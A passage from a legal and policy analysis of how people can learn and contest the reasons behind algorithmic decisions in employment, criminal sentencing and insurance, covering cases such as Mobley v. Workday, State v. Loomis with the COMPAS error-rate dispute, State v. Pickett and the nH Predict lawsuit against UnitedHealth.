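The rules are stricter for the most serious decisions. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

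A warehouse worker whose ordinary employer uses scheduling software gets none of this and has to rely on the GDPR and the AI Act. Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to notify workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but it doesn't require them to give reasons. The EU has postponed the duty to notify until December 2027.

### What Uber and Ola drivers obtained

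Drivers had already won some of these rights in court. In 2020, several drivers, mostly from the UK, sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in the Netherlands after the companies gave only partial answers to requests for their data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in the drivers' favour in April 2023.

In one case, Uber had closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. It argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, so they weren't solely automated. The court considered the human involvement little more than symbolic and ordered Uber to explain the logic behind the closures. In the other cases, it ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data to allocate rides and set fares. It also ordered Ola to disclose how it used drivers' earnings profiles and fraud probability scores. The companies had to give the main factors and their weight, but not the full algorithm.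 The court rejected their claim that trade secrecy justified withholding this information.

The drivers learned that they had profiles and fraud scores, and gained a right to know what these were for. A general privacy notice would probably not have told them that. But later in 2023, the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber had still not properly explained its decisions about two drivers, despite a court order, and owed €584,000 in penalties.

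### Mobley v. Workday

American applicants have no general right of access like the GDPR's, so they often have to sue to learn how a system treated them. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that its screening tools discriminated against him and blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him, as Hale reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (2026). Workday denies discriminating.

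Workday argued that it was not liable under employment discrimination law because it was not Mobley's prospective employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to proceed, on the theory that employers had made Workday their agent by delegating part of their hiring to it. In May 2025 she provisionally let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim.

In June 2026 the court refused to dismiss further claims, including disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law, according to Sunil's *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (2026). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that a judge called this argument "odd" for a company based in the state. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

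Mobley started with very little evidence that software had rejected him. One of his best clues was a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He couldn't know which employers had switched on Workday's AI features, what the software had recommended about him, or how it had treated other applicants over 40. In 2025 the court ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled AI features from HiredScore, a company it had bought. Workday also disclosed that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period covered by the age claim, a figure its lawyers used to argue that the group would be unmanageably large.

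Mobley would have learned from a Local Law 144 notice that an employer was using a scoring tool, but not what the tool had done with his application. The audit the law requires could have helped only with his race claim, because auditors don't have to test for age or disability. To prove that a tool disadvantages older applicants, he needs results for many people of different ages, which Workday and its customers hold.

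### Is a match score a consumer report?

Erin Kistler's suit against Eightfold avoids this problem because she doesn't have to prove discrimination. She argues that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and that its match scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

The statute's definition of an agency covers companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about consumers to supply reports to others. Its definition of a report is also broad, and includes information on someone's "personal characteristics" that an employer uses in hiring. A score that predicts who will succeed in a job fits those words reasonably well. Eightfold's best reply is probably that it only supplies software that employers use to evaluate their own applicants. That reply would be much weaker if the plaintiffs could prove that Eightfold added data from outside sources, so the dispute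 over where its data comes from could decide the case.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supported the plaintiffs' general theory in an October 2024 circular on algorithmic scores for hiring. It withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with its other guidance, so the court will have to interpret the statute without it. For wilful violations, the statute allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of financial loss, so a company that scores millions of applicants could owe hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

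Kistler still needs the court's help to establish basic facts, including whether PayPal ever saw a score for her. Even if she wins, future applicants' own reports would not show whether the scores disadvantage older people, which Mobley is trying to find out.

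## What do the rules require in criminal justice?

Job applicants like Mobley and Kistler had to sue before they could find out what software had done with their applications. A criminal defendant starts in a stronger position, with a judge, usually a lawyer, and a constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information. Eric Loomis had all of these in Wisconsin in 2013, but he still couldn't find out how a computer program had classified him as likely to offend again.

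### The score in Loomis's file

Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached. COMPAS, a commercial tool made by a company then called Northpointe, estimates how likely people are to reoffend. It uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from 1 to 10, for risk before trial, risk of any new offence and risk of a violent one. Loomis scored high on all three.

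The report warned against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the high scores were factors in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

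Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge could not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

### Why the court found no breach of due process

Loomis's main objection on appeal was that he could not check whether his scores were accurate, because Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the judge had used a confidential report that the defence never saw.

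The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in July 2016. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), reasoned that Gardner had been unable to answer the report at all, whereas Loomis and his judge had the same copy of the assessment. It listed his answers to 21 questions, such as 12 previous arrests, which he could check. He could also argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong.

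This rule deals with information that a judge has and a defendant lacks, but Northpointe had kept the formula from both of them. Loomis could confirm the 12 arrests but could not learn how much they had raised his score. The parties also disagreed about whether COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men, and the court approved its use of gender without settling which was true. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available". The court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief on the subject.

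Loomis also argued that COMPAS predicts how groups behave, so the judge had not sentenced him as an individual. The corrections department itself said that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. Bradley accepted that a sentence determined by the score would raise a due process problem, but found that the judge had given the score little or no weight. Loomis's lawyer had supported that finding by conceding that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

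Still, the main evidence of how much the score mattered was the judge's statement, made while defending his sentence, and judges may not know how much a score influenced them. In *Algorithmic Injustice*, Freeman (2016) argued that the court failed to protect Loomis's due process rights. The US Supreme Court declined to hear *Loomis v. Wisconsin* in 2017.

### Does a caution tell a judge what a score is worth?

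The Wisconsin court did restrict how judges use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every background report with a COMPAS assessment must state these limits and warn the judge that:

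- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring
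- its makers intended it for corrections staff, not for sentencing

These warnings are useful, but a judge can't learn from them how much weight to give a score. If she sees an 8 in a Black defendant's file, the third warning might lead her to treat it as a 6, disregard the score, or note the warning and carry on. She would comply with the ruling in each case. Nor can she tell from the lack of a Wisconsin study whether the scores there are too high or too low. She would learn more from the share of people in Wisconsin with an 8 who were arrested again within two years, especially with a breakdown by race. The state could publish that figure even if Northpointe kept its formula secret.

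The limits are also hard to apply. A score may inform the decision about whether someone can safely stay in the community, but not the decision to imprison him, and for Loomis the alternative to probation was prison. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the ruling by adding that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. An appeal court would struggle to tell the difference from a transcript, since a judge who relied on the score can list other reasons too. (Some judges simply disregard the scores.)

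### ProPublica, Northpointe and the arithmetic of error rates

The warning about race reflected a dispute that had begun seven weeks earlier. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, matched them with criminal records, and counted who reoffended within two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

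Northpointe replied that a rating meant much the same for both races. Among defendants rated medium or high, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. This is a rough version of what statisticians call calibration, in which people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whichever group they belong to.

Both sides' figures were correct. Suppose a tool labels everyone in two groups of 100 people as high or low risk. In both groups, 60% of the people labelled high risk reoffend, and 20% of those labelled low risk do. The groups differ only in their base rate, the share of people who reoffend overall.

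| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend overall | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Labelled high risk | 75, of whom 45 reoffend (60%) | 25, of whom 15 reoffend (60%) |
| Labelled low risk | 25, of whom 5 reoffend (20%) | 75, of whom 15 reoffend (20%) |
| Did not reoffend, but labelled high risk | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Reoffended, but labelled low risk | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

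The labels are equally reliable for both groups, as Northpointe argued. But a person in Group A who will never reoffend is about four times as likely to get the high-risk label, which is ProPublica's kind of complaint. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this follows from a formula:

false alarm rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk. For Group A this gives 1 × 0.67 × 0.9, or 60%. If two groups have the same v but different p, they can't have both the same false alarm rate and the same m, unless the tool makes no false alarms. In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

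A developer could equalise the false alarms by setting a higher threshold for Group A, but then "high risk" would mean something different for each group, and two people with identical records could get different labels because of their race. A judge reading a score needs it to mean the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who would not have reoffended has reason to care more about false alarms.

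Both sides also used records of arrests and charges to measure reoffending, and Northpointe's reply doesn't address the error this can introduce. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. A score can then be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate how many Black defendants commit crimes.

ProPublica found the disparity without the formula, but it needed individual scores and court records of outcomes, which were available in Florida and might not have been elsewhere. The formula alone could not have revealed the error rates, because they depend on who is assessed and what those people do afterwards. The same was true of Epic's sepsis model.

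### What outsiders could not find out

Data on outcomes could not show how COMPAS had produced the scores. ProPublica had also estimated that Black defendants scored higher than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal records. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker tried to reconstruct part of the formula from the Florida data. They concluded that ProPublica's estimate rested on a wrong assumption about how scores change with age, which anyone with the formula could have checked directly.

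Rudin and her colleagues also found people with long criminal records who had surprisingly low scores. Some of these scores may have come from mistakes in the data, but outsiders couldn't tell. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler has described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with a very good record of rehabilitation who was refused parole and then found a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment. He could point to the error but could not prove how much it mattered, because the weights were secret. The Wisconsin court had offered Loomis the same safeguard, a chance to check the answers.

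The secrecy around COMPAS is harder to defend because much simpler models have predicted about as accurately. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid built a model with only two inputs, a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It was right about 67% of the time on the Florida data, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. Abrahamson's opinion in *Loomis* had already cited a 2014 study in which four basic facts about a person predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

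Northpointe, by then renamed Equivant, objected that Dressel and Farid had said COMPAS used 137 inputs when its risk scale used only six. That makes the secrecy harder to justify, since a report could easily show six inputs and their weights. Dressel and Farid's result supports the case for interpretable models, although a simple model would not remove the disparity that ProPublica found, because Chouldechova's formula applies to simple models too.

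### Opening the tools in Idaho and New Jersey

Idaho took the opposite approach to Wisconsin in a 2019 law on pretrial tools, which judges use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Builders must let the public inspect, audit and test the documents and data they used to create and validate a tool. Nobody can use trade secrecy to block access to the tool in a lawsuit, and defendants can review all the calculations and data behind their own scores. Rodríguez could have used such a right to work out how the wrong answer had affected his score.

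O'Shaughnessy classes the law as a broad requirement for transparency about models and data, rather than one that prescribes a particular kind of explanation. An earlier version of the bill would have banned any tool not shown to be free of bias. Legislators dropped that condition, which would have been hard to apply because a tool can pass Northpointe's test for bias and fail ProPublica's. The law also does not cover sentencing, so it would not have applied to a score used as Loomis's was.

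A New Jersey court gave the defense access to a secret program's source code without relying on any special statute. Prosecutors had charged Corey Pickett with murder after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City, and part of their evidence was DNA from a gun and a ski mask. Because the samples contained DNA from several people, prosecutors used TrueAllele, a program that calculates how much better a mixture fits a suspect's DNA than a stranger's. Its developer, Cybergenetics, offered to let Pickett's expert inspect the source code, about 170,000 lines, under strict conditions, including handwritten notes only and liability of $1 million for a leak.

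In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to TrueAllele's source code under a protective order, which lets the defence team study the code without making it public. The court rejected the prosecution's argument that published validation studies were enough to show that TrueAllele worked. It noted that people connected with the developer had taken part in many of the studies, and that coding errors in a competing program had affected 60 cases in Australia.

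This limits the case for validation that London and others make in medicine. Validation measures how often a program errs across the samples tested, but a coding fault may appear only with an unusual mixture that no study included. A defendant needs to know whether the program erred on his sample. He needs the studies as well as the code, because reading the code won't show how often the program errs in practice.

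Part of the difference between *Pickett* and *Loomis* is procedural. Pickett challenged evidence before trial, where the prosecution has to show that a scientific method is reliable. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail such a test, and Bradley replied that the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. A defendant therefore has more power to challenge software that helps convict him than software that helps sentence him.

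### Policing and courts under the AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict that a person will commit an offence based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police, prison and probation services may use AI tools to assess the risk of reoffending if the tools don't rely solely on profiling, but the Act classes them as high-risk. The high-risk list also includes AI that evaluates the reliability of evidence, and AI that helps judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The duties for these systems start in December 2027.

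Developers must register policing tools in the closed part of the EU database, where only the Commission and certain national authorities can read the entries. Systems that assist judges go in the public part. A defence lawyer might therefore find a tool like COMPAS in the public database if a court ran it, but would not if a probation service did.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation in both areas, but EU or national law can restrict it. Where it is restricted, people can't rely on the GDPR instead, because a separate directive governs the personal data that police and other criminal justice authorities process. That directive gives people access to their data, but its list of what they can obtain omits the kind of information CK won from Dun & Bradstreet, the logic of an automated decision.

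### Where proposed Rule 707 stands

In August 2025, the committee that drafts evidence rules for US federal courts published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. Rule 702 already requires a party whose expert witness relies on AI to show that the expert's methods are reliable. But that rule doesn't clearly apply if a party offers the AI's output directly, or through someone who merely "pressed the button", as Judge Jesse Furman puts it in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). For example, a police officer could present a facial recognition match without knowing how the system works. Rule 707 would hold such evidence to the same standard as an expert's opinion.

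Most commenters thought "machine-generated" evidence was too broad a term. In May 2026 the committee revised the rule instead of advancing it. The new draft covers only AI, requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence.

Under the committee's draft note, judges should usually exclude the output of a system that nobody can explain. A party can overcome this by having an expert show how the system was trained and that validation studies found a low error rate. This is a sensible compromise because it allows good test results to substitute for an explanation. Judges should also ask whether the training data represents the population in the case, whether independent evaluators have tested the system, and whether the other side has had enough information about it. COMPAS would have done badly on several of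 these questions in 2016, although the rule would not have helped Loomis at sentencing.

The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether it needed the rule at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. It met in Boston on October 15 and opened with a panel on deepfakes, the subject of another draft rule, Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already put the earliest possible effective date for any version more than three years away.

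Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt University suggests another way to close the gap in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Witnesses generally can't repeat in court what another person told them, because that is hearsay, and Bellin would extend the definition to statements by AI. He points out that no rule now squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Furman considers hearsay a poor fit because the remedy for it is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. But courts already admit some hearsay, such as routine business records, without cross-examination when the circumstances make it trustworthy, so they could plausibly do the same for a well-tested program.

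## What do the rules require in insurance?

Insurers use predictive models to decide whether to sell someone a policy and at what price (underwriting and pricing), and later to decide what to pay for when the customer falls ill or has an accident. Different rules apply at each stage. The underwriting rules mainly concern whether a model disadvantages particular groups, while the rules on medical coverage mainly concern whether a clinician has judged the individual patient.

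### Colorado's insurance law

Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, bans insurers from using external consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. External data includes credit scores, shopping habits, home ownership and court records. The law is separate from the state's general act on automated decisions.

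A difference between groups breaks the law only if the data correlate with a protected characteristic and lead to disproportionately bad outcomes for that group, beyond what the insurer's losses and costs reasonably explain. Suppose a car insurer's use of credit scores raises Black drivers' average premium by 12%. The insurer has a defence if those drivers' claims also cost 12% more, but would struggle to justify the increase if their claims cost only 4% more. New York City's hiring audits make no similar allowance for differences that other factors explain.

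The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) spells out insurers' duties. It originally covered only life insurers, but since October 2025 it has also covered private car insurers and health plans. The board of directors or a board committee must oversee the use of external data. The insurer must keep an inventory of every data source and model, explain any material change to it, monitor how the models perform, and document how it chose its suppliers. The insurer keeps all these duties even when it buys a model from another company. Car and health insurers' first full compliance reports were due on July 1, 2026. The report can't exceed ten pages, and an officer must sign it. Otherwise, the insurer must submit a plan to correct its failings.

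Insurers give all of this to the regulator under the statute's confidentiality provision. They must also have complaint procedures that give customers "information necessary to take meaningful action" after an adverse decision based on external data, but the regulation doesn't say what that information is. Telling a driver only that she had a poor "risk score" would presumably fall short, because she could do very little with it. If she learned that a court record had raised her premium, she could check whether the record was hers.

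O'Shaughnessy notes that rules about process suit regulators because they don't require regulators to fully understand each complex model. Their weakness is that an insurer can keep excellent records of a discriminatory model. Testing is supposed to address this, but insurers usually don't know their customers' race. In a 2023 draft for life insurers, the division proposed that insurers estimate race from names and addresses, then compare approval rates across racial groups. A statistically significant gap of five percentage points or more would have led to further tests to find which data caused it. The 2025 regulation refers to the division's testing requirements but contains none itself. Its framework is also narrower than the statute because it is designed to detect only racial discrimination.

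### New York's circular and the model bulletin

In July 2024, New York's insurance regulator, the Department of Financial Services, issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which sets out how it interprets existing law. The letter covers underwriting and pricing, according to *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance* (Gaul and Potesky, 2024). It therefore doesn't help a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment.

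It expects insurers to test for discrimination in three steps. They first check whether a model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, they ask whether they have a legitimate and fair reason for using the model. If they do, they still have to look for a less discriminatory way to serve the same purpose.

This circular requires insurers to tell applicants much more than Colorado's regulation does. If an insurer refuses someone, limits their cover or charges them more, its reasons must include details of all the information behind the decision and the specific source of that information. The insurer can't justify a vague answer by saying that a supplier's algorithm is proprietary. Suppose a life insurer turns down a man because a data broker's file suggests that he smokes. The insurer would have to tell him about the entry and where it came from, which would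 allow him to dispute it, but would not have to tell him how the model weighed it.

Many life insurers also offer a fast route that replaces the medical examination with external data or AI. An applicant who can't use it must get the reasons within 15 days, according to Mayer Brown (2024). But the circular's definition of external data excludes some of the most revealing records an insurer can buy. Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024) lists the exclusions: prescription drug data, motor vehicle reports, criminal history searches, and a service through which insurers exchange information about applicants. The circular probably still applies if an AI system processes these records, since it covers AI separately.

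Most other states have done less. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' association, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and by 2025 more than 20 states had issued a version of it. It covers every type of insurer and every stage from marketing to claims, whether or not the insurer uses external data. But its wording is milder than Colorado's. According to a comparison published by JD Supra, Colorado's life insurers "must" establish a governance framework, while insurers under the bulletin "are encouraged" to write a programme for their AI systems. Insurers must still follow the discrimination laws behind the bulletin, which also describes the documents an investigator may request.

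The association has also drafted an evaluation tool, a questionnaire about how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that use, which systems carry the highest risk and what data they rely on. About a dozen states arranged to test it during 2026. The answers are meant for examiners rather than customers, and the questionnaire should help examiners who have never inspected a model ask the right questions.

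### Life and health insurance in the EU

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It leaves out car and home insurance, as well as private insurers' handling of claims. From December 2027, a woman whose life insurance quote is unusually high should be able to ask what part a model played. If the same company's software later helps reject a claim on the policy, she will have to rely on the GDPR.

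In August 2025 the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion on insurers' AI systems that the EU AI Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk. EIOPA addressed the opinion to national supervisors and based it on existing insurance law, so it gives customers no new rights. EIOPA expects insurers to be able to explain a system's results meaningfully, in plain language for customers and in more technical depth for supervisors and auditors. Where an insurer can't fully explain a model, EIOPA accepts other safeguards, such as closer human oversight.

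The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2022 position on credit models, since withdrawn, allowed no such substitute. EIOPA's flexibility seems reasonable for software that sorts incoming claims by urgency, but it is harder to defend for refusals, because a person overseeing a model nobody can explain may be unable to tell when a refusal is wrong.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

In May 2022 Gene Lokken went into hospital in Wisconsin with a broken leg and ankle. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. The insurer, part of UnitedHealth Group, later stopped covering his post-hospital care. Lokken's estate and other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool used by its subsidiary naviHealth.

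The two sides disagree about almost everything the tool does. The plaintiffs' allegations below come from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The company's replies come from two UnitedHealth Group filings, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) and *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

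| | The plaintiffs allege | UnitedHealth replies |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool does | It compares a patient with similar patients, and UnitedHealth uses the result to fix how much care it will cover | It estimates a patient's length of stay and later needs, and helps staff choose dates for reviewing coverage |
| Who refuses care | The tool, in place of doctors, because staff had to follow its rigid criteria or risk dismissal | Only doctors, who don't rely on the tool. The care coordinators who use it can approve care but can't refuse it |
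| How often appeals succeed | Patients overturn more than 90% of refused claims | It denies this, and says that part of the allegation seems to use figures for the whole market |

No court has decided which account is true. UnitedHealth's position seems to have changed, or at least become clearer. The 2025 opinion recorded the company's denial of "any use of nH Predict", but the company's 2026 memorandum describes how care coordinators use it.

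Medicare patients normally have to finish a four-stage appeal before they can sue. None of the plaintiffs had, but Judge John Tunheim let them proceed in February 2025. They alleged that UnitedHealth sent a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got close to the end of the process, so that no case ever reached a court. Judges assume that allegations are true this early in a case, so Tunheim did not decide whether UnitedHealth did this.

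Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because the Medicare Act overrides most state law on these plans. The remaining two are about breach of contract. UnitedHealth told customers in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their care, and the plaintiffs say software made those decisions. The lawsuit is now about who decided, so it won't directly settle whether nH Predict's estimates were accurate or whether Lokken needed more care.

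That also limits what the plaintiffs can see. The March 9 *Order* (2026) of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records from its internal AI Review Board and evaluations of the staff who recommend care. It doesn't have to produce the source code, the data, or the rules and medical guidelines behind the tool. This is sensible for a contract claim, since an instruction from a manager might show whether a doctor felt free to disagree with an estimate, but code can't.

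The same order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. UnitedHealth started using the tool and a new review company together, so the increase can't be attributed to the tool alone.

On September 1, 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth add the filed-rate doctrine as a defence, which can stop courts from questioning prices that a company has filed with its regulator. The defence matters because the plaintiffs say they overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). The court had not yet certified a class, so the case formally covered only the named plaintiffs. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until December 31 to request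 class certification and set the trial for no earlier than December 2027, but in September the court told the parties to propose new dates.

### Rules on coverage algorithms

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to decide whether care is medically necessary based on the individual patient's circumstances, including their medical history, their doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A doctor or another qualified professional must review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare said in guidance that insurers may use tools like nH Predict to predict how long a patient will stay, but can't end coverage on the prediction alone. The insurer must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer qualify.

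California adopted similar rules for other health insurance in SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. An insurer's software must use the patient's own clinical details and can't rely solely on data about a group. Only a doctor or another competent licensed professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. State regulators can inspect the software, and the insurer must describe its use in written policies but need not mention it in the letter to the patient. Arizona requires a medical director to personally review each such refusal. Texas goes furthest and bars reviewers from using an automated system to make any part of a refusal.

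These laws would not have helped Lokken, because the clause in the Medicare Act that ended most of his estate's claims also blocks most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. State insurance law also generally doesn't apply to employers who pay their workers' medical bills themselves. Colorado's insurance regulation makes a health professional ultimately responsible for refusals informed by a model, but only if the model uses external data, which for health plans excludes medical records. A tool that predicted how long a patient would stay from medical records alone could fall outside the regulation.

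The government has also begun to use such tools. In January 2026 Medicare started WISeR, a six-year trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments before Medicare pays. Traditional Medicare had previously required prior approval for very little. The trial covers treatments that the agency considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations, and excludes nursing stays. A clinician has to confirm every refusal. But the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves, adjusted for the quality of their work, which gives them a financial incentive to refuse requests. A patient who received a list of medical reasons for a refusal wouldn't learn about that incentive from it.

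### A refusal of further nursing care

Suppose an 81-year-old woman enters a nursing facility after breaking her hip, and her Medicare Advantage insurer uses a prediction tool as UnitedHealth describes. The tool estimates a stay of 17 days, so a care coordinator schedules a review for day 15 and refers the case to one of the insurer's doctors. Medicare pays for such a stay if, among other conditions, the patient needs daily skilled care and can in practice get it only in a facility. The doctor reads that she can walk 50 metres with a frame, concludes that she could have her therapy at home, and ends coverage on day 18.

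Her first letter arrives on day 16, because the insurer must give at least two days' notice. The letter must state when coverage ends, when she becomes liable for the bills, and how to appeal, but it doesn't have to give a reason. She has until noon on day 17 to request a fast appeal to an independent reviewer, so she must decide whether to contest the refusal before she knows the reason for it.

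If she appeals, the insurer must send a second letter explaining in detail which Medicare rule it applied and which facts about her led it to do so. The letter will presumably mention the 50 metres and the possibility of therapy at home, but the insurer does not have to disclose the 17-day estimate, how far off such estimates tend to be for patients like her, or whether it judges its coordinators by how closely stays match the estimates.

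The insurer could say that none of this is relevant, because the doctor applied Medicare's criteria and never used the estimate. That is a good answer if the patient clearly no longer qualified on day 15, but a weaker one if the case was close. If the tool had predicted 25 days, the coordinator might not have scheduled the review until day 23, and the patient could have had another week of therapy before anyone asked whether she still needed it. The letter would accurately justify the refusal without explaining its timing.

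The patients suing UnitedHealth also argue that their insurance documents required the company to give them an accurate written list of every basis for a refusal. If they are right, and a prediction was one of those bases, the contract required UnitedHealth to disclose it, although no Medicare rule mentions including predictions in refusal letters.

### What appeals can reveal

A single refusal letter would not show that an insurer's refusals were often wrong, but appeals at least mean that someone else reviews some of them. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for prior approval, in full or in part, in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

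Reversal rates count only the refusals that somebody appealed, so they don't show that four in five of all refusals were wrong. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes a viral post that made a similar mistake. The post said UnitedHealth had an AI with a "90% error rate", but the figure in the lawsuit is an alleged reversal rate for appealed refusals.

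In KFF's data, about 117 of every 1,000 refusals led to an appeal, and 96 of those appeals succeeded. The share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10%, if the 883 unchallenged refusals were all correct, to about 98%, if they were all wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the true share well below the 82% success rate for appeals, but very ill patients may not appeal however strong their case is.

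A successful appeal doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake. The doctor may have sent in a missing test result, or the insurer may have conceded to avoid a hearing. If the plaintiffs are right that UnitedHealth issued new refusals to patients who had just won their appeals, one patient could appear in the figures several times.

The best remedy is to check refusals that nobody appealed. Inspectors at the US health department did this for a random sample of prior-approval refusals by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers during one week in June 2019. They found that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the reversal rate on appeal, but 13% of 3.2 million refusals a year would still be more than 400,000.

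For a tool like nH Predict, inspectors would also need the predicted dates. In 2023 STAT reported that managers at naviHealth had set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the tool predicted. If coverage kept ending on the predicted day, and independent doctors found that many of those patients still qualified, that would be strong evidence that the prediction was influencing refusals, whatever reasons the insurer gave in its letters.

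## How is an explanation of a model's output produced?

Several of the laws described so far require a company to give reasons for a refusal, but they mostly leave it to the company to find them. The common methods for finding these reasons can produce different ones for the same refusal.

In an invented example, an employer's screening software scores applicants on two traits, long experience and a gap in employment, and the pass mark is 55.

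| Applicant has | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither trait | 50 | Refused |
| Long experience only | 60 | Passed |
| Employment gap only | 30 | Refused |
| Both traits | 30 | Refused |

Ana has both traits, so she scores 30 and the employer refuses her.

### Points scores, small trees and additive models

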